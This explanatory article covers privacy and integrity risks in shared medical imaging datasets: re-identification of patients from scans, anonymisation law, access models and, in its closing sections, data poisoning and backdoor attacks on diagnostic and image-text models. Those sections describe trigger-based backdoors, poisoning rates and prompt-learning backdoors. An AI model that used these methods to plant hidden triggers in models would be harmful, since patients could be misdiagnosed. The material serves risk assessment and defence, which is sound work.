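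Macpherson and colleagues likewise tested their network on ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR without retraining it. Their dataset description, *UK Multi-hospital Longitudinal Chest Radiograph Dataset for Patient Reidentification (2006–2019)*, reports high performance from image content alone, but notes that badly aligned or cropped images in the external datasets caused some false matches.

Not all of this performance comes from anatomy. Packhäuser and colleagues suspect that the way a hospital processes images leaves patterns that help to link a patient's scans. Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026), in *LAPIS*, tested a similar possibility on ChestX-ray14 images that they had compressed and rebuilt. When they compared each patient only with other patients whose X-rays came from a similar setup, the AUC fell from 0.961 to 0.921. Anatomy probably accounts for most of the remaining performance.

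Patients with many scans also have a large effect on these tests. Someone with 50 X-rays supplies 1,225 possible same-patient pairs, while someone with two supplies one. Paul and colleagues therefore used at most 100 such pairs per person.

### Brains, eyes and tissue samples

Nebbia, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models*, found that embeddings from foundation models could be used to retrieve a patient's other images, even though nobody had trained the models to match people. This worked for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. A hospital that publishes embeddings instead of images may therefore still expose its patients to re-identification.

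Engelmann and colleagues objected in a 2026 reply that near-identical images explained the result. If a technician photographs an eye twice in a minute, the two pictures share framing and lighting, so almost any similarity measure will pair them. Such a match is weak evidence that a scan taken a year later would also match.

In *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*, Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026) avoided near-duplicates by keeping only one image of each region of the eye per visit and camera. They trained a network specifically to match retinal photographs, using 227,004 images of 21,851 eyes from a long-running Dutch health study. In searches that each covered several thousand eyes, none of them in the training data, the network ranked the correct eye first for 99.7% of photographs from the Dutch study, 97.2% from UK Biobank and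 97.6% from an American study of eye disease. Near-duplicates therefore can't explain why retinal matching works, though they may still explain much of what Nebbia and colleagues found with models that weren't trained for matching.

The evidence about general-purpose models is stronger for the brain. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on scans of 150 people, repeated over several years. One model trained on brain scans ranked the right person first 92% of the time. A model trained on ordinary photographs managed 82%, and one trained to outline organs managed 14%. Random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. Matching on 15 anatomical measurements, without a foundation model, ranked the right person first 75% of the time.

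These results also mean that defacing offers only limited protection against re-identification. Bajar and colleagues cite their earlier experiment with four defacing methods, in which they could still identify 66–73% of the people from features of the brain. As with faces, the rates would presumably be lower in a much larger collection.

Researchers have also reported re-identifying patients from other types of image. Ganz, Ammeling and colleagues (2025), in *Re-identification from histopathology images*, found that fairly simple networks could re-identify patients from microscope slides of their tissue "with substantial accuracy". Seibel, Brügge and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Eye-dentity*, trained a simple classifier on embeddings of OCT scans and reported that foundation models make re-identification possible. *Towards All-in-One Medical Image Re-Identification* presents a single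 model that matches several types of scan, so an attacker may not need to build a separate model for each type.

### From a match to a name

Linking two images shows only that they probably come from the same person. To name that person, an attacker needs a named reference image or enough identifying details from the linked records. Packhäuser and colleagues suggest that a named X-ray could come from a stolen CD, an accidental release or a breach at a hospital or insurer.

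Anyone with such an image already knows something private about the patient, so how much more a match reveals depends on the attacker. An insurer's employee might learn a lot from the linked records, while a thief who has the patient's whole medical record might learn nothing new.

Rui Santos and colleagues argued in a March 2026 commentary that the risk from foundation models is manageable. According to AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*, they point out that predicting a patient's age, sex or ethnicity is different from identifying the patient. They consider linking records to a person unlikely without "deliberate intent and substantial auxiliary data", and call for standard privacy audits, protections built into training and updated laws.

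They are right to separate demographics from identity. Some of the brain models tested by Bajar and colleagues revealed a person's sex with about 90% accuracy, but knowing someone's sex only halves the search. The need for deliberate intent is less reassuring when a collection is open to everyone, because the publisher can't keep out people with that intent. The auxiliary data could also be as little as one named scan.

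How easily somebody could get that scan depends on its type. *Retinal imaging in an era of open science and privacy protection* (2025) argues against treating retinal images as biometric data, partly because good ones require special equipment and no large identification database is linked to them. Those obstacles make it hard to identify a random stranger from a retinal photograph, but they don't protect a patient whose retinal images, stored with their name, were on a laptop their optician lost.

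Linking images can also cause harm before anyone knows the patient's name. If one collection gives a patient's hospital and another gives an unusual diagnosis, matching the images puts both facts in one record, which may be enough to single out the patient. Bajar and colleagues note that European Data Protection Board guidelines from July 2026 treat linkage as a separate test of whether data are anonymous.

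The patients most exposed to such links tend to be the sickest. About 43% of the patients in ChestX-ray14 have X-rays from more than one examination. Paul and colleagues found that half of the images from these patients showed a disease or other abnormality, compared with 27% of images from patients examined once.

A stronger claim is that a scan can identify a patient even without another scan of them to compare it with. In *MirrorNet*, Simkó (2026) trained a model to turn a scan into a non-medical picture of the patient and reported a "recognisable likeness". The abstract supports this with an average pixel error, which doesn't show that a stranger could use the picture to find the patient.

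### How often a match is right

Suppose an attacker has a named chest X-ray and searches a collection of 30,805 people (the number in ChestX-ray14), making one comparison per person. Even if the network has a sensitivity of 90% and a false match rate of only 1 in 10,000, each search will produce about three false matches because it involves over 30,000 comparisons.

Let N be the number of people searched, π the chance that the target is among them, s the sensitivity and f the false match rate. The share of matches that are right is then about

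πs / (πs + (N − π)f)

If the target is certainly in the collection, the search produces on average 0.9 true matches and 3.1 false ones, so a match is right about 23% of the time. That falls to about 0.3% if there is a 1% chance that the target is in the collection.

Publishing patients' ages and sexes with the images can greatly reduce false matches. An attacker who knows the target's age and sex might need to search only the 300 people who fit, rather than the whole collection.

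| People compared | Chance the target is in the collection | True matches per search | False matches per search | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,805 | Certain | 0.9 | 3.1 | 23% |
| 30,805 | 1% | 0.009 | 3.1 | 0.3% |
| 300 | Certain | 0.9 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.009 | 0.03 | 23% |

Narrowing the search by a factor of 100 therefore helps the attacker about as much as using a network with a false match rate 100 times lower. Replacing exact ages with ten-year bands may be an easy way for a publisher to make matches less trustworthy.

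The accuracy in the example is realistic for some images. On the Dutch retinal photographs, Vargas Quiros and colleagues could set a threshold that rejected 1% of correct pairings and accepted only about 1 in 10,000 incorrect ones. (That estimate rests on two or three errors, and the network could usually compare a photograph with several others of the same eye.)

The chest X-ray network was much less selective at its standard threshold of 0.5, where it wrongly matched 1.8% of different-patient pairs. In a search of 30,805 people, that would mean about 550 false matches. Its AUC of 0.994 doesn't reflect this problem, because AUC doesn't depend on how many non-matching patients there are for each true match.

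The 99.6% success rate in the ranking test doesn't contradict this. The test checked only which image ranked first, and at least 99.6% of the searches had another image of the patient to find. As with faces, some image ranks first even when the person isn't in the collection. Macpherson and colleagues say they had not established the relationship between threshold and database size for forensic use.

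### Running the test before release

A hospital can test this better than an outsider because it knows which images belong to the same patient. It needs patients with scans from at least two visits. It should first remove near-duplicates, as Vargas Quiros and colleagues did, because matching two images taken in the same minute would exaggerate the risk.

The curator then runs an existing matching network on the images, or trains one on some of the patients and tests it on others. It's worth trying more than one network. *Ensuring data protection for eye images* compares two kinds of embedding for spotting altered copies of an image and finds one better with flipped copies and the other with cropped ones. The method also needed a new threshold for each dataset.

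The choice of comparison images matters too, because the network may just be recognising the scanner if both images of each patient come from one scanner and the images of other patients come from another. Vargas Quiros and colleagues compared images of each eye with images of other people's eyes from the same side, taken with the same device and showing the same region.

The curator should next search the whole collection for each test patient and record whether the right person ranks first and how many other patients pass the threshold. The search should then be repeated with all of that patient's other images removed. Any match in this second search is false, so the results show what an attacker would see when looking for someone who was never in the collection.

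Measuring a low false match rate takes many comparisons. If the curator finds no false matches in 30,000 independent comparisons, the true rate is probably below about 1 in 10,000. Comparisons that reuse the same few hundred patients are not independent, so they leave more uncertainty than the same number of independent comparisons would. Paul and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole patients to calculate their margins of error.

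Bajar and colleagues suggest that hospitals also calculate a single linkability score,

D = ∫ p(t | same) · max(0, P(same | t) − P(different | t)) dt

where t is the similarity score of two scans. The formula takes all the pairs from the same person and averages how strongly their scores favour "same" over "different", counting zero when they don't. A result of 0 means that the scores never favour a link, and 1 means that they separate the two groups perfectly. On the 150-person brain collection, the five models scored between 0.26 and 0.93. The result depends on what share of pairs the curator assumes to be true matches, so two hospitals can compare their scores only if they make the same assumption.

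Errors in the hospital's own records can distort all of these figures, because the test counts a correct match as false if one of the scans was filed under the wrong patient. The same network can help find these errors. In the first round of their audit of the Dutch images, Vargas Quiros and colleagues had an expert review 414 images that didn't resemble others labelled as the same eye. The expert found that 215 had the wrong identity, 178 showed no visible anatomy, and only one was definitely filed correctly. Packhäuser and colleagues suggest also using such a network to check whether any patient appears in both the training and test data, which developers want to keep separate.

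If the test finds many matches, the hospital can publish fewer details with each image, restrict access or alter the images. Finding few matches is less conclusive, because somebody may build a better network after the images are public.

### Altering images to hide identity

Some researchers try to change an image enough to prevent matching while keeping the signs of disease. *Deep Learning-based Re-identification and Anonymization of Chest Radiographs* (Packhäuser, 2025) describes one such method, PriCheXy-Net, in which one network slightly warps the X-ray. During training, a second network checks whether abnormalities are still detectable, and a third checks whether the patient is still recognisable. Packhäuser reports that this reduced the AUC for matching from 0.818 to 0.577, close to chance, with little effect on the detection of abnormalities.

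That result looks much weaker against an attacker who adapts. Paul and colleagues trained new matching networks on images that PriCheXy-Net had altered, and these reached an AUC of 0.826 when matching X-rays from different examinations. They attribute the gap to the earlier test having matched altered images to their own originals. But their networks also scored 0.784 on that task, so retraining probably explains much of the difference.

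Their own method, LAPIS, compresses each X-ray into a block of numbers, z, arranged in 128 layers. Training concentrates information about identity in eight directions across those layers, which a matrix U describes. The program removes the patient's values in those directions and inserts a mixture of two other patients' values, a₁ and a₂, in random proportions λ and 1 − λ:

altered image = G(z − UUᵀz + U[λa₁ + (1 − λ)a₂])

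G is the network that turns the numbers back into an image. The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* (2026) reports that Santos and colleagues recommend the same general approach of separating clinical patterns from identifying details.

Paul and colleagues compared several methods on ChestX-ray14. For the last column, they trained a diagnostic model on each version of the images and tested it on unaltered X-rays.

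| Version of the images | AUC for matching across examinations | AUC for matching to the original | Original found by simple image comparison | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.974 | 0.999 | 100% | 0.812 |
| Compressed and rebuilt only | 0.961 | 0.983 | 94.3% | 0.798 |
| Random noise added | 0.897 | 0.912 | 71.8% | 0.741 |
| PriCheXy-Net | 0.826 | 0.784 | 22.4% | 0.768 |
| LAPIS | 0.791 | 0.868 | 34.7% | 0.786 |

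Of the three alterations, adding noise reduces accuracy the most and protects patients the least. LAPIS protects patients better than PriCheXy-Net against an attacker who has an X-ray from another visit. PriCheXy-Net is better against someone who has the original image, because it bends the X-ray, which changes the outlines of the anatomy that LAPIS mostly leaves in place.

Paul and colleagues report that LAPIS reduces diagnostic performance by 0.012, but that is relative to images that they had compressed and rebuilt. The full loss relative to unaltered images is 0.026, which is the relevant figure for a hospital deciding whether to alter its images. The loss is larger for some diseases, such as emphysema, which shows up as a faint change in texture. For emphysema, the loss was 0.034 even relative to the rebuilt images.

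Other designs let the publisher choose how much to remove. *Semantics versus Identity* (2025) describes one for chest X-rays and retinal photographs, which discards features associated with identity and has a diffusion model redraw the image from the rest. Its developers used one matching network for training and a different one for testing, which is fairer than reusing the same network, though a real attacker could also train a new one on the altered images.

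None of these methods makes chest X-rays anonymous. With LAPIS, an image from the same patient still scores higher than one from a stranger 79% of the time, and a simple comparison finds the original for about a third of the altered images. A hospital might reasonably use such a method alongside restricted access if it has checked that the altered images still work for the diseases its users study. It would have to alter the images before their first release, because altering ChestX-ray14 now would not affect the copies people have already downloaded.

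## Choosing between open and controlled access

Cleaning and altering scans reduces the risk to patients without removing it, so a publisher also has to decide who can access the scans and on what terms. The loosest arrangement lets anyone download the scans. Some publishers ask users to register first with a name and an e-mail address. Others require a signed agreement, often after a training course. The strictest arrangement is a secure environment, where researchers analyse the scans on the publisher's computers and take away only their results.

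| Access | Misuse it hinders | Cost to researchers | What the publisher can do if something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | None | Almost none | Take down its own copy |
| Registration | Very little, because users can give false details | A few minutes | Also write to users who gave a real address |
| Signed agreement with training | Careless sharing, and re-identification by people with a job or reputation to lose | Time for the course and approval; people without an institution may not qualify | Also demand deletion and act against a user who broke the terms |
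| Secure environment | Copying the scans, or comparing them with named images from elsewhere | Slower work, a limited choice of software, and difficulty combining collections | Also end access at once |

None of these arrangements lets a publisher recall existing copies. A downloaded file works without the publisher's permission. The publisher can't check whether users who promised to delete their copies did so, and anyone who finds a leaked copy has made no such promise. A secure environment mostly avoids the problem because users never receive the scans, but only if the publisher chooses it before the first release. Even then, the publisher can't recall results and trained models that users have already taken out.

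Agreements also vary in what they forbid. Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024), in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, report that almost all agreements for brain imaging repositories ban attempts to re-identify participants, but only some ban passing the data on. If an agreement lacks the second ban, a careful researcher can comply with it and still give the scans to someone who handles them carelessly.

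Access rules protect less against poisoning, but a secure environment does give all its users the same copy, so nobody can trick them into downloading an altered one.

Strict rules hold back medicine as well as individual researchers. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, cite an analysis of one brain imaging initiative whose shared data led to 913 publications. Collecting the data again for those studies would have cost an estimated $0.89–1.71 billion. This is a good argument for sharing scans but a weaker one for open downloads, since researchers can also publish from data they obtained under an agreement.

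### What has gone wrong so far

In November 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York announced that unnamed individuals had entered patients' information into AI tools for radiology research without the patients' permission. The information included medical record numbers, examination numbers, dates and diagnoses, but no names or addresses (Stempniak, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*). Weill Cornell suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted, and said it had found no sign of misuse.

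That case didn't involve a public collection, and nobody is known to have re-identified a patient. The data were still far from de-identified, because anyone with access to the hospital's system could use a record number to look up a patient's name.

UK Biobank, a large health study, gives its data only to approved researchers, but this restriction evidently did not keep all of the data private. Pernet and colleagues cite a March 2026 Guardian report that confidential health records from the study had been exposed online. They use the case to illustrate the danger of supplying too much data alongside brain scans, and don't mention anyone being identified.

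Medical photographs have also turned up in datasets scraped from the web. Ars Technica reported in September 2022 that an artist who goes by Lapine had searched the LAION-5B dataset with a recent picture of herself and found photographs of her face that her doctor took in 2013. LAION-5B, which developers use to train image generators, lists the web addresses of billions of images but does not store the images themselves. Deleting an entry therefore leaves the photograph on its original website and in any copies that developers have downloaded.

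Of these three cases, only Lapine's includes a reported match between a medical image and a person, and she made the match herself. But a stranger with her photograph could have run the same search.

There is no known case of an outsider identifying the patient in a de-identified scan, but this is only mildly reassuring. An insurer or neighbour who succeeded would have little reason to disclose it, and the publisher of an open download would have no way to detect it.

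### The two HIPAA routes

HIPAA gives US hospitals two ways to de-identify data, after which it no longer restricts who can have them. Besides removing the 18 listed types of identifier, a hospital that uses the safe harbor route must have no actual knowledge that somebody could identify a patient from what remains. The list includes full-face photographs and "any comparable images". The other route, expert determination, requires a qualified expert to conclude that the risk of identification is very small. There is no fixed number for "very small". Jwa and colleagues describe three things that an expert often considers:

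- whether the data have features that distinguish one person from another
- whether some outside source links those features to names
- whether there is a way to connect the two.

MIMIC-CXR, the Boston chest X-ray collection, fits HIPAA's safe harbor route fairly easily. A chest X-ray is not comparable to a photograph of a face, so a hospital that has removed the other identifiers can publish it. This holds even though neural networks can match chest X-rays from the same patient, because under US health department guidance, knowing about studies of re-identification methods doesn't in itself count as actual knowledge that the data could identify someone.

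Matching networks deserve more serious attention because chest X-rays are distinctive and the networks can link those from the same patient. The choice between open and controlled access would therefore depend mainly on who has named X-rays of the patients in the dataset. Hospitals and insurers have them, but the public generally doesn't.

A head MRI collection is harder because the facial features in a scan can count as a comparable image, as Jwa and colleagues explain, which is one reason researchers remove them. Defaced collections can be shared on OpenNeuro, an open platform that requires HIPAA de-identification and makes researchers destroy any key linking participants to their code numbers. Jwa and colleagues argue that defaced scans satisfy both HIPAA de-identification routes, because face recognition would rarely succeed in a realistic search.

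HIPAA binds only certain organisations, such as hospitals and insurers. Many researchers outside these organisations follow it anyway, partly because they are confused about whom it covers.

### The proposed NIH rules

NIH, which funds much of US medical research, has proposed going further than HIPAA. In December, NIH (2025) published a draft policy that would require the research it supports to protect certain types of data with controlled access. A repository would have to check users' identities, review each request in advance, meet security standards and restrict sharing with certain countries, so registration alone would not count as controlled access.

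The list of protected data includes images of the face or head, with no exception for defaced scans. A new NIH-funded head MRI study therefore couldn't normally go on an open platform like OpenNeuro. The main exception is for participants who explicitly agreed to open sharing, provided their institution also judges the risk very low. The list also includes "personal health data", a broad category that would probably cover new chest X-rays with diagnoses attached.

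Data that researchers have already shared would need a risk assessment but not new controls, so ChestX-ray14 could remain an open download. This concession is reasonable because so many copies already exist.

NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) collects the responses NIH received by the 18 March deadline. NIH doesn't appear to have issued a final policy as of early December 2026. A publisher planning to release head scans should probably assume that controlled access is coming, and ask participants now whether they would accept open sharing.

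### Anonymous to whom?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data, but its test for anonymity is stricter than HIPAA's. Data are anonymous only if nobody could identify a person by means "reasonably likely to be used". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explains the test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

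The chance of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero, for every patient in the collection, given the cost, the time, the available technology and any other information someone could get. Someone can identify a person without knowing their name, by distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in EDPS v SRB in September 2025 that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. After a Spanish bank failed, an EU agency collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors, then sent them to an outside firm under code numbers. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) explains that such coded data are not always personal for the recipient. However, the agency could identify the people when it collected their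 comments, so it had to tell them who would receive the data.

The guidelines apply this reasoning to a hospital that sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. If the institute has no reasonable way to identify the patients, the data may be anonymous for the institute but remain personal data for the hospital. They would still be personal data for a contractor that analyses scans on the hospital's instructions, because the hospital's ability to identify patients would count.

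The test is hardest to pass for an open download, because anyone might receive the data. The EDPB's list of people to consider includes neighbours, rogue employees, unethical companies and cybercriminals. Limiting access shortens the list, but a signed promise not to identify anyone is not enough. The guidelines distinguish a ban in a contract from a ban in law, and say that contracts should only complement technical measures. If a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data to somebody who can identify the patients, the data may count as personal for the recipient too.

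The guidelines suggest three checks:

- whether any patient's record is unique within the collection
- whether somebody could link it to records elsewhere
- whether somebody could infer something about a particular person from it.

Data that pass all three are anonymous. Data that fail one need closer analysis.

MIMIC-CXR would fail the first check, because hardly any two patients have the same combination of images, reports and intervals between scans. It would also have difficulty passing the second, because the guidelines say that measurements of a patient's physical state may pass if they vary over time, and ribs change slowly. A laboratory in Paris that keeps the collection on a secure server and has no named X-rays of Boston patients could still plausibly argue that the data are anonymous in its hands. That argument would be much weaker if MIMIC-CXR were an open download, because its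 recipients could include insurers and other hospitals that do have such X-rays.

The defaced head scans on OpenNeuro have the same problem, because a participant's neighbour or doctor can download them. Jwa and colleagues wrote in 2024 that shared brain scans would at best count as coded personal data under the GDPR. The court's ruling gives a publisher that tightly controls access a better case for calling its scans anonymous, but it barely strengthens the case for an open platform.

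Pernet and colleagues are less worried. They argue that hospitals monitor access to their named brain scans closely, so matching against those scans isn't a reasonably likely means of identifying someone. The EDPB also assumes that people will generally obey the law, but says that evidence of similar bans being broken can rebut this. The Weill Cornell case is modest evidence that people can use patient records in unauthorised ways despite a hospital's rules, although nobody seems to have been trying to identify anyone.

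EU law may change again. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar holder-by-holder test to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Context Is Not a Loophole*, a digidata blog post about the July guidelines, treats the outcome as unsettled, so publishers should work with the existing definition for now.

### When the model leaves the secure environment

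A model trained on a controlled collection can carry personal data out of it. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that regulators should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. To qualify, the model must pose an insignificant risk both that someone extracts training data directly from it and that someone obtains such data by querying it, even by accident.

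Regulators may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a hospital's employees can use. The tests might include membership inference and model inversion, but according to the opinion, passing them is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. A hospital that runs a secure environment should therefore treat a request to export a trained model as a request to release data until tests suggest otherwise.

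### How experts rated brain data

The November 2026 consensus by Pernet and colleagues is meant to give publishers a starting point for brain data. Participants first listed the kinds of data they knew of and rated each from 1 (no risk) to 5 (high risk). Their 22 lists yielded 51 items, which the researchers merged into 34. The first ratings mixed two questions, so a second survey asked separately how likely it was that somebody could name the person (re-identification) and how well the data distinguish one person from another (singling out). Three small groups then met online to discuss the results and revise some ratings.

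| Type of data | Re-identification rating | Singling-out rating | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head MRI or CT with the face | 4 | 5 | Identifiable |
| Head MRI or CT with the face removed | 2 | 4 | Distinctive |
| Raw PET scan | 3 | 3 | Distinctive |
| Table of brain measurements | 1 | 3 | Distinctive |
| Map of brain activity during a task | 1 | 2 | Low likelihood |

Only one of the 34 types, unaltered MRI or CT, was rated identifiable, while 20 were rated distinctive and 13 low likelihood. Pernet and colleagues conclude that 38–67% of the types could be shared with minimal restrictions. The lower figure covers the 13 low-likelihood types, and the higher one adds ten distinctive types with a borderline singling-out rating of 3.

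Defaced head MRI is in neither group because its singling-out rating is 4. The higher figure includes raw PET scans, which can show a face depending on the radioactive tracer. The experts recommend removing the face from these scans if there is any doubt.

The ratings cover only the images, not details such as age and postal code, which can make identification easier. They also apply only to people without visible abnormalities of the skull or brain. This excludes patients with tumours or strokes, whose scans make up much of what a hospital would want to publish.

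The process had weaknesses too. Participants recruited their colleagues, all of them became authors, and the final discussion groups had four to seven members each. Most are brain imaging researchers, who benefit when data are easy to share. Their knowledge of the scans is valuable, but a panel with more privacy specialists might have given higher ratings.

Jwa and colleagues reached a similarly reassuring conclusion by simulation. They created artificial people with 1,000 random features each, then added noise until a program could match only about 10% or 38% of 157 people. The Mayo Clinic group had found these rates for scans defaced with PyDeface, about 10% before filling in an average face and 38% after. Jwa and colleagues then enlarged the simulated population and measured how quickly the match rate fell.

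| People who might be the participant | Match rate, defaced scans | Match rate, face filled in |
|---|---|---|
| 157 (the original experiment) | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| 6,500 (Black women aged 25–29 in the Pittsburgh area) | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| 70,000 (all women aged 25–29 there) | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 865,000 (all adults aged 20–49 there) | 0.03% | 0.6% |

The simulation assumed that facial features are random and independent, which isn't true of real faces, so its exact numbers deserve little weight. The general pattern is sound, but it isn't reassuring if an attacker already knows which study someone joined. The simulation also used age bands of five years or more, whereas brain imaging collections typically give exact ages.

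The consensus is not independent confirmation of this result. Jwa is an author of both papers, and the consensus cites the simulation.

A publisher can release some parts of a dataset openly and control access to the rest. A head MRI study could offer its activity maps as an open download, perhaps with a table of brain measurements and age bands, and keep the defaced scans under controlled access. The consensus didn't cover chest X-rays, but a similar division would make sense for them. Openly releasing the labels and a small sample of images from patients who agreed to open sharing would let researchers decide whether to apply for the full collection.

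## What poisoned images do to a diagnostic model

An attacker who alters training images or labels can make a diagnostic model less accurate for everyone, less accurate for one group of patients, or wrong only when an image contains a trigger. Researchers have found the last kind of attack, called a backdoor, quite easy to create in the laboratory, and ordinary tests don't reveal it. It is less clear how many images an attacker would have to alter in a large collection.

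### How false labels change a classifier

Training adjusts a model's weights to fit false labels in the same way as true ones. The harm depends largely on whether the false labels follow a pattern.

Suppose an attacker picks a fraction e of the images at random and reverses their labels for one disease. With unlimited data, a model would learn to give an image the probability

p′ = e + (1 − 2e)p

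where p is the probability it would have learned from correct labels. If e is 10%, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.82 and one of 0.20 becomes 0.26. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUC doesn't change. Real collections are limited, though, and rare diseases suffer badly. If 1% of 100,000 images show a disease, reversing 10% of the labels leaves 900 correct "disease present" labels alongside 9,900 false ones.

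False labels can do more damage when they all concern one kind of patient. Suppose the attacker changes a share r of the "pneumonia: present" labels to "absent", but only for patients over 80. For those patients, the model learns

p′ = (1 − r)p

If an attacker changes 60% of a group's pneumonia labels to "no pneumonia" (r = 60%), a patient in that group whose probability should be 0.80 gets 0.32, which a hospital might well read as no pneumonia. For 300 pneumonia images from patients over 80, this means changing only 180 labels. The model must be able to recognise the group from the image or the attached data, but this isn't difficult, since some models can already identify a person's sex from brain images.

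To create a backdoor, an attacker typically adds a trigger to some of the training images and gives them all the same false label. In a slightly simplified version of the formula in Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, training then minimises

Σ loss(f(x), y) + Σ loss(f(B(x)), t)

where f is the model. The first sum covers the clean images x and their labels y. The second covers the poisoned images, where B(x) is an image with the trigger added and t is the label the attacker wants. The model can make both sums small, because ordinary images don't contain the trigger and responding to it costs nothing on them. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, looked inside a network that they had trained to misread traffic signs. They found groups of units that became active only when the trigger was present.

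### Why an ordinary test misses a backdoor

Here are invented results for four pneumonia models, each tested on held-back X-rays from the same 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have pneumonia. The test labels are all correct.

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Pneumonia found (of 200 patients) | Pneumonia found in patients over 80 (of 20) | Pneumonia found after adding the trigger (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
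| Clean | 90.0% | 180 | 18 | 180 |
| Scattered false labels | 84.0% | 160 | 16 | 160 |
| False labels for patients over 80 | 88.8% | 168 | 6 | 168 |
| Backdoor | 90.0% | 180 | 18 | 4 |

The scattered false labels noticeably lower the overall accuracy. The false labels for patients over 80 lower it by only 1.2 percentage points, which a developer could dismiss as chance, but a breakdown by age exposes the problem. The backdoored model matches the clean one in every column except the last, which a hospital could fill in only if it knew the trigger.

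Real experiments show the same pattern. When Gu and colleagues put a backdoor into a network that reads handwritten digits, its error rate on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the trigger worked more than 99.9% of the time. They contrast this with other researchers' earlier experiment, in which poisoning 10% of the training data made a network misclassify one class 99% of the time, a failure that anyone testing the network would have noticed.

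A test can be even less informative if the held-back images come from the poisoned collection. If the attacker changed the labels of patients over 80 throughout the collection, the test will count many of the model's missed cases as correct. Testing on images from a separate source, with labels that physicians have checked, avoids this problem but won't reveal a backdoor.

### Experiments on medical images

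Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, poisoned PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of chest X-rays only 28 pixels a side. Tamang added a small visible patch as a trigger to 1% of the 4,708 training images, or about 47, and changed their labels from pneumonia to normal. The resulting model classified 98.9% of pneumonia X-rays with the patch as normal, compared with 2.9% for a model trained on clean data. Its accuracy on ordinary images was no worse.

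With 10% of the images poisoned, the trigger worked every time, but ordinary accuracy fell to 75.6% on average and varied widely across five training runs. An attacker who poisons more images than necessary may therefore be easier to notice. It isn't clear how well these results apply to full-size X-rays, where a patch of the same size would cover much less of the image.

In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) added triggers to brain MRI slices without a tumour and labelled the slices as tumours. A background change too faint to see worked on every test image, and a slight distortion of the whole image worked on 96%. For skin photographs, they left the pixels unaltered and used 335 photographs that already had pen marks on the skin, labelling them all malignant although 294 showed benign lesions. The model then called 96%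 of pen-marked test images malignant.

The researchers conclude that poisoning "as little as 10%" of the training data is enough. They took that figure from earlier papers, including *BadNets*, and didn't test a lower one, so it isn't an established minimum. In the skin experiment, the 335 poisoned photographs made up 10% of the malignant class but only 5% of all 6,700 images. The researchers also skipped normalisation, a common step that rescales the brightness of each image, because it can erase the background trigger. Their 100% success rate may not hold for a developer who normalises the images.

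An attacker could also tamper with a scan before it becomes an image. A CT scanner measures how much radiation passes through the body from many angles, and software reconstructs an image from these measurements. In *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, Yang, Chen and colleagues added a faint trigger to the measurements without changing the reconstruction software. They targeted a classifier used to detect COVID-19 in the reconstructed images.

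The trigger worked 98.4% of the time. Reconstructed images with the trigger scored 0.98 for similarity to the originals (1 means identical), compared with 0.62 when the researchers added a simple patch to the measurements. A radiologist looking at the images with the trigger would probably not notice anything wrong. The high accuracy on ordinary images deserves less confidence, because the data came from only 160 people and the researchers split it at random by image, so slices from one patient could have been in both the training and test sets.

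| Images | Share poisoned | Type of trigger | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy of a clean model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chest X-rays | 1% | Visible patch | 98.9% | 86.9% | 86.6% | Tamang |
| Small chest X-rays | 10% | Visible patch | 100% | 75.6% | 86.6% | Tamang |
| Brain MRI | 10% | Invisible background change | 100% | 100%, counting triggered images | Not given | Nikulins and colleagues |
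| Brain MRI | 10% | Slight distortion | 96% | 97%, counting triggered images | Not given | Nikulins and colleagues |
| Skin photographs | 5% | Pen mark | 96% | 95%, counting triggered images | Not given | Nikulins and colleagues |
| Chest CT | Not given | Faint change to the measurements | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.8% | Yang and colleagues |

A poisoned test set can inflate a model's accuracy. Nikulins and colleagues included triggered images with the attacker's labels in their test set, so the model's accuracy rose each time the backdoor worked.

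### Models that combine images and text

Some medical foundation models learn from images paired with text. To classify an image, such a model computes embeddings of the image and of a short description of each possible diagnosis, then picks the description whose embedding is most similar to the image's. A hospital can adapt the model with little computation through prompt learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a short block of numbers, called the prompt, that goes in front of each diagnosis.

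Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, showed that a prompt can carry a backdoor. They tested four models on six datasets of chest X-rays and tissue slides. In one set of colon tissue images, poisoning 8 of 288 training images (2.8%, though the paper says 5%) made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. On chest X-rays, it succeeded 96.5–100% of the time.

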